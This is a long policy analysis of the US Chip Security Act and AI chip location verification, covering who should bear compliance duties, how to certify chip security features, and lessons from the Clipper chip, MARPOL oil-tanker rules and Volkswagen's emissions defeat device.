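The original bill was fairly close to a technology mandate. It would have required each product to be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms, although its definition of a mechanism included physical security and it did not prescribe a technique. The June amendment is mainly a performance standard. It requires reliable verification that a chip has not gone illegally to a country of concern, and lists options for achieving it.

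Two of the four options need no device. An auditor can count chips by serial number, or a cloud company can declare that its stock is complete. The declaration option could cover a large share of the market, because the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity are all headquartered in the United States. Their foreign data centres could probably comply using inventory records they already have reason to keep.

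The required result is also narrower than in 2025. The first bill was about whether a chip was at the place named in its licence. Under the June wording, the mechanism has to detect illegal diversion to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that Commerce names. Moving a chip licensed for Malaysia to Thailand might break ordinary export law without being something the mechanism has to detect. Neither version's main requirement covers a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, which Commerce addressed separately in an interim rule of 16 November 2026.

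Commerce could still turn part of the Act into a technology mandate by requiring the software check for particular countries or buyers. Politicians often describe the Act as if it already required the check for everyone. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December 2026 that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged" so the government can tell where it goes. The June amendment would permit that policy, but also a rule that relied mostly on visits and paperwork.

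### Comparing the possible duty holders

Ideally, a legislature would give each duty to someone who knows whether the chip is compliant, can fix it if it isn't, and has enough to lose from a penalty. No firm in the AI chip supply chain fully meets all three conditions.

| Duty holder | What it knows | What it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Chip identities and direct customers | Circuit design, firmware and signing keys | May lose track of a chip after the first sale |
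| Fabricator | How many chips it made, and for whom | Production | Seldom knows the final user |
| Exporter | Declared buyer and destination | The shipment and the terms of sale | May be a small reseller or a shell company |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which server, and who bought it | Assembly, repairs and warranty | Loses a sale when it refuses a buyer |
| Data-centre operator | Where the chips are and who rents them | Physical access and the network connection | May be the one diverting them |

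The **designer** is the natural party to hold responsible for anything inside the chip. Only Nvidia can sign firmware that an H100 will accept, so a server maker ordered to add a location check would have to ask Nvidia for it. Designers are also few, known to regulators and rich enough to pay penalties. However, they cannot make an owner keep a chip connected. If Nvidia were liable for every chip that stopped responding, it would have a strong reason to avoid suspicious customers, but it would also be penalized for failures it could not prevent. A fairer duty would cover the quality of the check and what the designer does when a chip stops responding.

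The **fabricator** can contribute much less when a rule depends on software. TSMC cannot decide what firmware a chip will run two years later, so excluding it from the mechanism requirement makes little difference at present. That would change if a later rule required new circuitry, because an inspector might then want to check that TSMC had made the approved design.

The **exporter** is the easiest party to fit into existing law, because exporting these chips already requires a licence. Nobody is entitled to a licence, so the Congressional Budget Office does not count a new licence condition as a federal mandate on business. An exporter can also write audit rights into its contract, which a designer that sold the chip to someone else may be unable to do. However, the role of exporter passes from firm to firm. A server maker may export a machine to a Malaysian distributor, which transfers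 it to a local cloud company, which re-exports it to Indonesia. Each step could make a new firm responsible for compliance, usually one with fewer assets and weaker ties to the United States.

Who must comply was already a source of confusion in 2025. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar smuggling case shows urgent need for bipartisan Chip Security Act* described the original reporting duty as applying to "chipmaker companies". The bill covered anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips, which could also be a server maker or a distributor.

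The **server maker** sits between the chip designer and the many buyers, so it can match chip identities to a machine's serial number, and it hears from the customer when a part breaks. But BIS should not rely on the server maker's records alone, as the Supermicro indictment shows, because employees who help divert servers may also prepare the compliance reports. Comparing those records with Nvidia's own data could reveal a discrepancy that the server maker had a motive to hide.

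The **data-centre operator** knows the most about a chip's location and has the most control over it, but its word is least reliable when diversion is most likely. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed, which US officials had investigated for suspected smuggling, and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology. The June amendment partly addresses this by accepting declarations only from US-headquartered companies and others that Commerce trusts. An untrusted operator would need an outside audit, a technical check or both.

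In practice, who does the work depends largely on the mechanism chosen. For a software check, the designer does most of the work and the operator keeps the chip online. For an audit, the exporter arranges it and the operator lets the auditor in. For a declaration, the operator does all the work. Commerce should name a duty holder for each mechanism, instead of one for the whole Act. If it leaves several firms jointly responsible for a missing chip, each will have a reason to wait for another to report it.

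### The sponsors' case and the industry's objections

The sponsors' main argument is that an export licence is of little use if nobody knows where the chip went afterwards. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needs confidence that its exports do not end up with the Chinese military. Huizenga presented the bill as a way to spread the best existing security practices and encourage new ones. He also said technical help from the administration and feedback from industry had improved it.

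They also argue that better checks could allow more exports. The original bill suggested that detecting smuggling might lead to "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries, and the June amendment directs Commerce to recommend such changes if it has any. This could give honest buyers a reason to accept the mechanisms. But buyers would bear the burden immediately, and the Act does not promise them easier licences in return.

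An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. This was a reasonable objection to the original bill, which would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. It is a weaker objection to the June amendment, which doubles the time, limits Commerce to techniques that are already feasible and allows audits where tracking does not work. Nvidia weakened it further in late November 2026 by announcing that some foreign cloud customers would have to run its tracking software. Still, software that works for cooperative customers may fail when an owner tries to fool it.

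Industry can also fairly complain that nobody has published an official estimate of what the mechanisms would cost it. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that the duty to hand over information would cost private firms less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year, but it left out the cost of audits, firmware and repairs because licence conditions do not count as mandates. The June amendment does require Commerce to analyse these costs before it writes the rule.

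Another objection is that a mechanism that communicates with an outside server gives attackers another way into the data centre, and that a central register would show a spy where the world's AI chips are. The June amendment requires Commerce to study new vulnerabilities and give priority to reducing them when it develops stronger mechanisms. But its general protection is a little weaker than that of the August 2025 draft, which did not require any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The June amendment changed this to "meaningfully undermine". The change lets Commerce accept a small risk in return for better detection, which seems defensible because any networked check carries some risk.

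### Kill switches, back doors and the Clipper chip

The dispute over kill switches began with a line in the May 2025 bill that called for a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have included slowing them down or switching them off. The bill also called for a study of workload verification, meaning checks on what a chip is computing. By the August 2025 draft, the limits on kill switches and geofencing had replaced both studies.

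Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that month that a deliberate off-switch creates a single point of failure that criminals or hostile states could exploit. Supporters of chip controls sometimes compare such a switch to the remote-wipe function on a phone. Reber replied that the phone's owner chooses to turn that function on and controls it. His case is strong when applied to kill switches, because a stolen command key might let an attacker shut down thousands of chips in hospitals, banks or military systems at once.

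His example was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Clipper encrypted telephone calls, but the government kept a copy of each chip's secret key, split between two agencies. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. To make this possible, each chip sent a block of data with every call that identified the chip and contained the call's key in encrypted form. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

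That check was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, and then use the government's strong encryption without giving investigators a usable key. Few people bought Clipper devices, many customers and civil-liberties groups opposed them, and the government had effectively abandoned the scheme by 1996.

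Clipper is a much closer precedent for a remote off-switch than for a location check. Clipper's stored keys gave the government access to private conversations, and an off-switch likewise depends on a special power that the chip's owner does not control. A location check need not give anyone access to a chip's data or the power to disable it, since the server only has to receive a signed reply and time it. Nvidia already holds the keys that sign its firmware, so attackers have a reason to steal them whether or not Congress acts.

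Blaze showed how the device's own user could evade the control while keeping the benefits, not how to break into anyone else's calls. A chip smuggler would want to do the same, so the designers of a location check have to treat the owner, as well as outsiders, as a possible attacker.

Foreign buyers may not accept the distinction between a location check and a back door. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A clause in US law that merely does not direct officials to require a kill switch will do little to reassure such buyers. They would probably be more reassured if independent experts could examine the firmware and confirm that it only reports a location.

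## Checking that the required feature is present and sound

If the Commerce Department requires covered chips to answer signals from a trusted server, an inspector who certifies that a chip complies is making four claims: its design contains a working check, the manufactured chip matches that design, the chip is running the approved firmware, and its owner can't easily interfere with any of this. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test.

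| Claim | Available check | When | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design contains the feature | Design review and type approval | Before the first sale | Later copies may differ |
| The chip matches the design | Conformity of production | During production | Every copy may share a flaw in the design |
| The firmware is the approved version | Signed firmware and attestation | At start-up and on request | The approved version may have bugs |
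| The feature resists interference | Independent security evaluation | Usually before sale | An attacker may try something the laboratory did not |

The Chip Security Act would also accept site audits and company declarations, which need none of these tests because they don't depend on anything inside the chip.

### Approving the design and checking the copies

Type approval is the official approval a design needs before anyone may sell copies of it. In Europe, a car maker submits documents and sample vehicles to a national authority, a designated laboratory tests them, and the authority approves the design if they pass. An AI chip designer could similarly submit the circuit plans for the relevant part of the chip, the firmware's source code and some finished chips.

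Reviewers would need the plans and the code as well as the chips. A bench test covers only the conditions the tester thinks of, and a chip could be designed to behave correctly only during the test, like a car with a defeat device. In ordinary chip testing, engineers mostly check whether a chip does what they intended, and much less often whether it does anything else.

A thorough review would be expensive. According to *LLM for SoC Security* (2023), verification already takes more than 70% of the time and resources in chip design, yet security verification has had limited success, partly because designers give security too little priority. A government's reviewers would have far less time than the designer's engineers, so they would probably have to concentrate on a small part of the chip, such as the block that stores the secret keys and signs the replies.

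The regulator would also have to decide how much one approval covers. The same processor may come with different amounts of memory or on different boards, and its firmware changes far more often than its circuitry. It would make sense to approve the hardware once and each firmware release separately, with a fast route for urgent security fixes. Without that route, a designer might have to choose between selling chips with a known flaw and shipping a fix that hasn't been approved.

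Conformity of production means checking that the units produced match the approved design. For cars, the authority first assesses the maker's quality controls and later checks records and tests some vehicles. For chips, some of these checks could cover every unit. Manufacturers already test each chip electrically before they sell it, and they could also test whether its key is present and its start-up check works. Checks that are too slow to run on every chip, or that destroy the chip, would be done on a sample.

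### How many chips to sample

Let q be the share of chips with a random fault and n the number an inspector picks at random. The probability that one chip is sound is 1 − q, and the probability that all n are sound is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. The probability of finding at least one faulty chip is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of chips are faulty, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty chip. When the faulty fraction q is small, the sample needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by q, so a fault one-tenth as common needs a sample about ten times as large.

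The cost of a chip matters when inspection destroys it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), uses a price of $30,000 for an H100. The table applies that price and leaves out the cost of the laboratory work.

| Share of chips that are faulty | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Value of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
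| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.025% | 11,982 | $359 million |

Total output hardly affects these numbers. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. A sample of 299 would include fewer than one in 13,000 of those chips, but it would be about as informative as a sample of 299 from a batch of 100,000.

If all 299 sampled chips are sound, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 4 million chips are faulty, but 1% is 40,000 chips. For a rule against smuggling, that uncertainty might be tolerable if the faults are accidental, because a smuggler would not know in advance which chips had them. It would be much less tolerable if someone had deliberately altered 1,000 chips for a secret cluster, because those would be 0.025% of the total and a sample of 299 would have only a 7% chance of including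 one.

The formula also assumes that the inspector chooses the chips and always recognises a fault. A producer choosing the sample could include only good chips. If the inspector recognises only half of the faulty chips, the sample needed to detect a 1% fault rate rises from 299 to 598. A sample also supports conclusions only about the production it came from, so if the factory changes its process in March, chips from January can't be used to judge those made in April.

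### A flaw that every copy shares

Sampling works for faults that affect only some chips. A design flaw affects every copy, so examining 299 chips is no better than examining one, and examining one helps only if the inspector knows what to look for. A chip with a badly designed signature check would pass every conformity test because it would match the faulty design.

This matters more when one design covers much of the market, as Nvidia's best-selling chips do. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved design has a 10% chance of containing a serious undiscovered flaw. If everyone uses the same design, the whole market has a 10% chance of being vulnerable. If ten independent designs share the market equally, the chance that more than half of it is vulnerable falls to about 0.015%.

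However, the chance that at least one of the ten designs has a flaw is 65%, and smugglers could look for that one. The regulator would also have ten designs to review, whereas it could spend ten times as much on reviewing a single design. Variety therefore protects well against a general failure, but much less well against a smuggler who can choose which chips to buy.

Fixing a shared flaw may be impossible. Designers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but Baker and colleagues note that hardware flaws typically can't be fixed after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so a regulator would be very unlikely to order it. The regulator would more plausibly stop relying on the feature and require site audits until newer chips had replaced the old ones. It would therefore be wise to keep the audit system running even if the technical check seems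 to work.

### Signed firmware and attestation

Besides checking its firmware's signature at start-up, a chip can compute a hash of each piece of firmware as it loads. A hash is a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip signs the hashes and sends them to a remote server, which compares them with reference values for the approved version.

This is the only one of the four checks that a regulator could repeat on every connected chip throughout its life. It doesn't need a sample, and it costs little once the server exists.

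A valid signature only proves that the holder of the key approved the firmware. The firmware may still have bugs, and an old version with a known flaw has a valid signature too. A rule should therefore name the acceptable versions as well as require a signature.

An attestation also describes the chip only at one moment, but some rules need the approved firmware to run all the time. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to cover the gaps, including a secure counter that records any firmware change, queries at random times, and electricity meters that show whether the chip was working between checks. A rule that requires only a monthly location report could do without most of these measures.

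An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware and keys that produce it. Attestations usually come from trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) considers these environments seriously limited by their weakness against physical attack and by the need to trust the manufacturer for their attestations. The cryptography can also become obsolete, and Ansari points out that if the method is built into the circuitry, the owner then has to replace the hardware.

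### Security evaluation and its record

The owner of a smuggled chip has physical possession of it, plenty of time and a financial motive to defeat its safety features. Independent security laboratories, which already work to two widely used standards, should judge whether a feature would withstand such an owner.

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that store keys and encrypt or sign data. Accredited laboratories test a module against a fixed list of requirements at one of four levels. For physical security, level 2 requires tampering to leave evidence. Level 3 also requires the module to respond when someone opens a cover, for example by erasing its keys. Level 4 requires it to detect intrusion from any direction.

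Common Criteria, an international standard, covers many more kinds of product. The maker writes down what the product protects and against which threats, and a laboratory examines those claims at one of seven levels of thoroughness. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a stronger product. If the maker's claims leave out attacks by an owner with physical access, even a high-level certificate is no evidence that the product resists smugglers. Governments can prevent this omission by publishing a protection profile, a standard set of claims for a whole class of product. Writing one for AI chips may be the most useful thing a regulator could do before requiring any feature that must withstand attacks by the chip's owner.

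Common Criteria laboratories also rate the difficulty of an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it takes. These ratings would help Commerce estimate the cost of defeating a mechanism at scale, as the June 2026 amendment requires. But attacking the first chip may take months of research, while attacking the thousandth may take only minutes. Commerce would need to know both the cost of the initial research and the cost of attacking each additional chip, because a smuggler can use the same research on a whole shipment.

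Such features have a mixed record, and certification has not always helped. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. One of the 18 experts they interviewed said that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had managed to obtain. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the confidential-computing and related start-up protections that it and AMD make. Ansari treats the repeated failures of SGX, an older Intel technology for isolating sensitive computations, as a warning that these protections are hard to get right.

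The number of vulnerabilities discovered is an ambiguous measure of security, since a company that looks harder will find more. Some products have also clearly improved. Owners of early iPhones could often bypass the start-up protection, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. However, Apple had years of attacks to learn from, and AI chip designers have had far fewer.

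Baker and colleagues also criticise the way companies develop AI chips. Security experts recommend a separate region of the chip used only for security, but Nvidia's chips use a processor that also does other work. Chip companies seldom ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. When Baker and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had no programme to pay for reports of flaws. Companies that do pay rarely offer more than $100,000, roughly the price of three H100s. Smugglers would probably pay much more to someone who could defeat a location check on thousands of chips.

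Most of this evidence comes from phones, PCs and server processors, so it doesn't show that anyone can defeat a particular function on a particular AI chip. Baker and colleagues' paper has not been peer reviewed, and they accept that existing chips might prove secure enough. But they think the security features of 2025's chips, or of the next generation, are unlikely to be robust. A regulator enforcing a rule against smuggling could reasonably rely on current features as one obstacle among several, but it should not treat a chip's signed reply as proof until outside experts have seriously tried to forge one.

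### Opening a finished chip

Proving that a chip was built correctly is much harder than building it correctly. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres. To compare a chip with its plans, a laboratory removes the layers one at a time, scans each with an electron microscope and reconstructs the circuit from the images. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes this kind of destructive analysis as a way to find hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuitry.

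The images establish only the physical layout. The laboratory must then show that the layout matches the circuit the designer described. It could instead rerun the designer's software, which converts the description into a layout, but Baker and colleagues cite 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for running it on a single modern design, and the software may not produce the same layout twice. They suggest saving time by working on several chips in parallel and scanning only the security block. The inspector would still have to confirm that the rest of the chip uses that block.

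Few designers could avoid the problem by making their own chips. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) notes that the cost of fabrication forces most companies to outsource it. Its threat model assumes that everyone in the design process is trustworthy and that the fabricator may be an attacker. Rearranging a finished layout could upset the chip's timing or delay an order that normally takes about three months, so monitoring production could reveal some changes that would be hard to find in the finished chip. This fits with *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, which says that hardware Trojans are mostly a risk during design and manufacture, while attacks that measure a chip's behaviour are mostly a risk in use.

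*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), surveys the ways an attacker could interfere with a chip from design through manufacture, and the defences against them. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection, so it proposes combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would carry out the checks, and companies would share production data by methods that protect their trade secrets.

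One component might be a signed record of each chip's history. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, describes a "digital thread" that connects design files and manufacturing data to the finished silicon, with independent validation. Such a record would make it harder to substitute a different chip. But a dishonest fabricator could still sign a false record, so the verifiers would also need to open some chips.

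The graded checks have a precedent in the US National Security Agency (NSA)'s three levels of assurance for custom chips in military systems. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* bases a chip's level on how much national harm a failure of the whole system would cause and how critical the chip is to that system. The highest level includes attacks that are feasible but expensive, according to NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), which covers reprogrammable chips. NSA is still adding to the system. In August 2026 it published a catalogue of 18 categories of threat to custom chips and its recommended practices for the lowest level, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

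A graded system for AI chips might put a location check meant to deter commercial smugglers at a low level and a compute meter for an arms-control treaty at the highest. It might also grade parts of the same chip separately, requiring close inspection of the block that holds the keys and lighter checks of the arithmetic units. The main obstacle is probably access to production data, which TSMC and its customers guard closely and would have little reason to share under a voluntary scheme.

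### When states do not trust the producer

In the cases so far, the designer has been on the regulator's side, or at least subject to its laws. US officials worried about smuggling mainly distrust the people who buy and resell Nvidia's chips. Under a treaty, China would also have to consider that Nvidia might have helped the US government hide something in the chips, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei. Baker and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the designer, the manufacturer, the data-centre operator and the user all cooperate with their government to deceive a foreign inspector.

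All four claims then become harder to establish. Showing that the chip matches its design is no longer enough, because the design itself could contain a back door. Reference values for the firmware are unreliable if the designer supplies them, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides produce them together. Someone would also have to cancel the designer's usual authority to sign updates, or the designer could replace the approved firmware after the inspection.

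They think inspectors could overcome these problems if designers disclosed the relevant plans, experts searched them for flaws, and laboratories took apart a random sample of chips to confirm that they matched the plans. Designers would be reluctant to give a rival state plans worth billions of dollars. Using open-source designs for the security block would let them reveal less. Several projects already publish such designs, but a treaty would need leading companies to put them into their chips.

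People who use protected processors to run cryptocurrency systems face a smaller version of the same problem. The workshop notes *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* discuss how to assure users that chips are sound without relying on the manufacturer's honesty, assuming that any useful analysis will destroy the chip.

The FlexHEG design, with its extra processor in a sealed case, is meant to make the part that needs inspecting as simple and open as possible. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research-funding agency. The plans for the extra processor, called the "guarantee processor", would be open source so that any state could look for back doors, and all the parties would monitor the supply chain for the processors and enclosures.

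The guarantee processor could combine its records with those of other chips and sign a limited statement, for example that a model took less than a given amount of computation to train. The owner would not have to reveal the exact amount or the model. The processor could also enforce rules, and the parties could decide whether the chip's owner or a group of states could change them.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might have to install a firmware update about every three months or else block the chip from operating. This would get security fixes to every chip, but the issuer could also shut chips down by withholding updates. Petrie and colleagues guard against a different risk by keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

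Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, though they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip. Standardisation would also make shared flaws a worse problem, because if every state's chips used the same guarantee processor, one undiscovered flaw could undermine the whole agreement. However, every state would have a reason to search for such a flaw.

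*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the design would still depend on the cooperation of very few companies and argues for treating FlexHEG as one of several layers of protection.

Baker and colleagues also recommend six layers. One uses security features inside the AI chip. Two use separate devices, one to record the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to be able to detect violations without the others, so violations could still be detected if one layer had a flaw.

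Baker and colleagues have the strongest doubts about features inside the chip. The same chip would both run the AI work and check it, so any improvement in security could slow or delay a very valuable product. Without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips, they expect such features to have flaws that nobody can repair. Separate devices could be simpler, and engineers could add some of them to existing data centres. But Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around these too until research has advanced considerably. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

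The sampling formula also applies to tamper-evident hardware, which Ansari favours. If a state had opened 1% of its chips and each opened chip showed a visible trace, inspectors who examined 299 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been opened, without destroying any chips. But they would need access to the data centres at short notice. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose top level, which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

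## When inspecting equipment can replace measuring conduct

An inspector can confirm that a chip has a sound location check and still know nothing about what its owner does. The government cares about the owner's conduct: whether the chip goes to China, or whether a company that may not buy it gets to use it anyway. Inspecting the equipment can replace measuring that conduct only if four premises hold:

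1. An inspector can see that the feature is there.
2. The feature keeps working after the inspector leaves.
3. When the feature works, it produces the required conduct.
4. The user cannot reach the forbidden result by another route.

EU law, for example, requires heavy lorries to have a speed limiter that holds them to 90 km/h. An inspector can test the limiter, and it usually keeps working. A working limiter keeps the lorry below 90 on a level road, and the driver has no other way to go faster. On a motorway with a 90 km/h limit for lorries, the police could almost stop measuring their speed. In a town with a 50 km/h limit, the limiter doesn't help, because a lorry with a perfect one can still drive at 80.

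The rates at which the premises hold multiply, so one weak premise can make the rule ineffective even if the others are strong. Suppose that 98% of units have a required feature, 95% of those features still work a year later, and 95% of the working ones produce the right conduct. The rule then secures the right conduct in about 88% of cases. If half the users have another route to the forbidden result, the figure falls to 44%, and inspecting to ensure that every unit had the feature would raise it only to 45%. Even these lower figures are probably optimistic, because the people who most want the forbidden result will look hardest for another route.

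### Discharge limits and equipment rules for oil tankers

Oil tankers provide the best evidence that inspecting equipment can work better than measuring discharges, because one treaty used both on the same ships. After a tanker delivers its oil, it needs water as ballast for the voyage back. Captains used to pump sea water into some of the empty cargo tanks, wash out others, and discharge the oily mixture before reaching port. In the teaching case *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, Mitchell (1995) puts the oil left clinging to the tanks at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. The world's tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way, about twice as much as they spilled in accidents.

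MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, sets three limits on what a tanker may discharge.

| Where the limit applies | Limit | How a state can detect a breach | Who can prosecute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 miles of a coast, and in protected areas | No visible trace of oil on the water | Air and naval patrols | The state that detects it |
| Elsewhere | 60 litres of oil per mile | Air and naval patrols | The state where the ship is registered |
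| The whole ballast voyage | 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity | Inspection of the tanks at the next loading port | Either state |

The voyage limit is the strictest. It allows a ship that can carry 100,000 tons of cargo to discharge less than 7 tons, compared with the 400 it might otherwise dump, so full compliance would remove more than 98% of the pollution.

All three limits are hard to enforce. A patrol aircraft can photograph a slick, but its crew can't easily tell how many litres per mile a ship is releasing, and at night they may see nothing. A state that earns money from registering ships has little reason to prosecute their owners. The voyage limit is easier to check, because a tanker that arrives with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped the residue at sea. However, the inspectors who could check the tanks are in oil-exporting countries, and detaining a tanker would delay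 their own country's customers.

MARPOL also requires two kinds of equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, so the water never touches oil. Crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil from the cargo instead of sea water, and the residue goes ashore with the rest of the oil. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast, and later ones needed both. An inspector in any port could check for the equipment, and the port state could detain a ship without it.

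*Regime Design Matters*, a 1994 paper by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell in *International Organization*, found that the equipment rule "produced dramatically higher levels of compliance" than the limits on discharge. In 1991, more than nine in ten large tankers had the equipment the treaty required for ships their age. There was no comparable count for discharges, but the available evidence, mostly oil-company surveys and estimates of the total amount of oil entering the sea, pointed to widespread violation.

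The two rules applied to the same countries over the same years, and owners had strong economic reasons to break both. The comparison is therefore unusually clean for a study of international law. Mitchell concludes that the design of the rules must explain the difference in compliance.

The industry obeyed the equipment rule rather than the discharge limits, even though it disliked the equipment rule and had to pay more to follow it. Segregated ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a new tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner, according to Mitchell's teaching case. Careful operation under the discharge limits could save $17,000 a voyage, because the ship lost less oil. Most shipping states opposed the equipment rule, while oil companies had helped to propose the discharge limits. Shipowners may have disobeyed the discharge limits partly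 because the saved oil belonged to the owner of the cargo, so an independent shipowner who did the extra work might see little of the $17,000.

Companies might have installed crude oil washing without a treaty, because oil prices were high and washing recovers oil that the owner can sell. They are much less likely to have installed segregated ballast tanks without one, so the new ships that carried them are stronger evidence that the rule worked.

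Mitchell attributes the equipment rule's success to how it fit into a system of compliance. The rule made violations more visible, carried severe and credible penalties, and cost governments little because it built on existing arrangements. Above all, it prevented violations rather than just deterring them.

The firms that shipowners depend on prevented violations of the equipment rules. A captain can discharge oil at night if the crew keeps quiet, but an owner who wants a tanker without segregated ballast needs a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. A classification society is a private body that sets technical standards for ships and surveys them, and insurers and ports rely on its certificates. All three firms deal with many owners and would be taking a risk to benefit just one. Even if they all agreed, any port could detain the expensive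 ship, and the owner would lose income every day it was detained.

These gatekeepers were not always strict. Maritime Reporter (1992), a trade magazine, complained that with so many competing classification societies, a substandard tanker could probably get a certificate from one of them. The OECD also found that flag states, port states, classification societies and insurers varied in how diligently they checked ships. Both were concerned with the general condition of ships, which a lax surveyor can overstate. A missing set of tanks is much harder to overlook, which may be why the equipment rule survived in an industry with uneven inspections.

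Segregated ballast comes close to satisfying all four premises. The tanks are part of the ship's structure, so inspectors can see them and owners can't cheaply remove them. Because the ballast water never touches oil, it stays free of oil whatever the captain intends. Oily water can still arise, but only when a captain puts ballast in the cargo tanks in dangerous weather or when the crew washes those tanks, as it must from time to time. Crude oil washing is weaker on the third premise, because the crew has to switch the equipment on and use it properly.

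Other equipment on the same ships has failed on the fourth premise. Ships carry a separator that removes oil from engine-room wastewater before the water goes overboard. Some crews fit a bypass, known as a "magic pipe", that sends the waste straight into the sea. In 2016 Princess Cruises agreed to pay a $40 million penalty in the United States after one of its ships had done this for years. An inspector could have found the separator on such a ship in working order without learning that waste was bypassing it.

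Mitchell measured compliance, which for an equipment rule means having the equipment. Having it is good evidence about pollution when the equipment nearly determines what the ship discharges, as segregated ballast does, but it would be poor evidence if the owner could leave the equipment idle.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesels had the required equipment, and it worked when regulators tested it. The mistake was to assume that it would keep working afterwards. American law limited a car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, to 0.07 grams per mile (about 0.043 grams per kilometre). From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesels that met this limit in the official laboratory test. Some used a trap that collects nitrogen oxides and periodically burns fuel to clear them. Others sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust to turn the gases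 into nitrogen and water.

In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers and a driver follows a fixed, published pattern of speeds. This makes results comparable between cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's engine software monitored the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. If these matched a test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. Otherwise it cut them back, which reduced wear on the trap and saved fuel or urea. Such software is a defeat device, a part or program that makes a required control work in the test but not in normal use.

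Engineers at West Virginia University were not looking for fraud when they found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned them to measure the real emissions of diesel cars sold in the United States, where limits were stricter than in Europe. They drove three cars on ordinary roads in California with portable instruments in the back. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km to Seattle and back.

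In road tests published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed at or below the limit, except on some hilly rural roads. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the instruments or to argue that no diesel could meet the limit on the road. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test on rollers at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator.

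The road measurements did not show why the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that it said would fix the problem. California's regulators tested repaired cars in 2015 and found that their road emissions were still far too high. When they and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to approve the 2016 models, Volkswagen admitted installing the software. On 18 September 2015, EPA announced the violation, which covered almost 500,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

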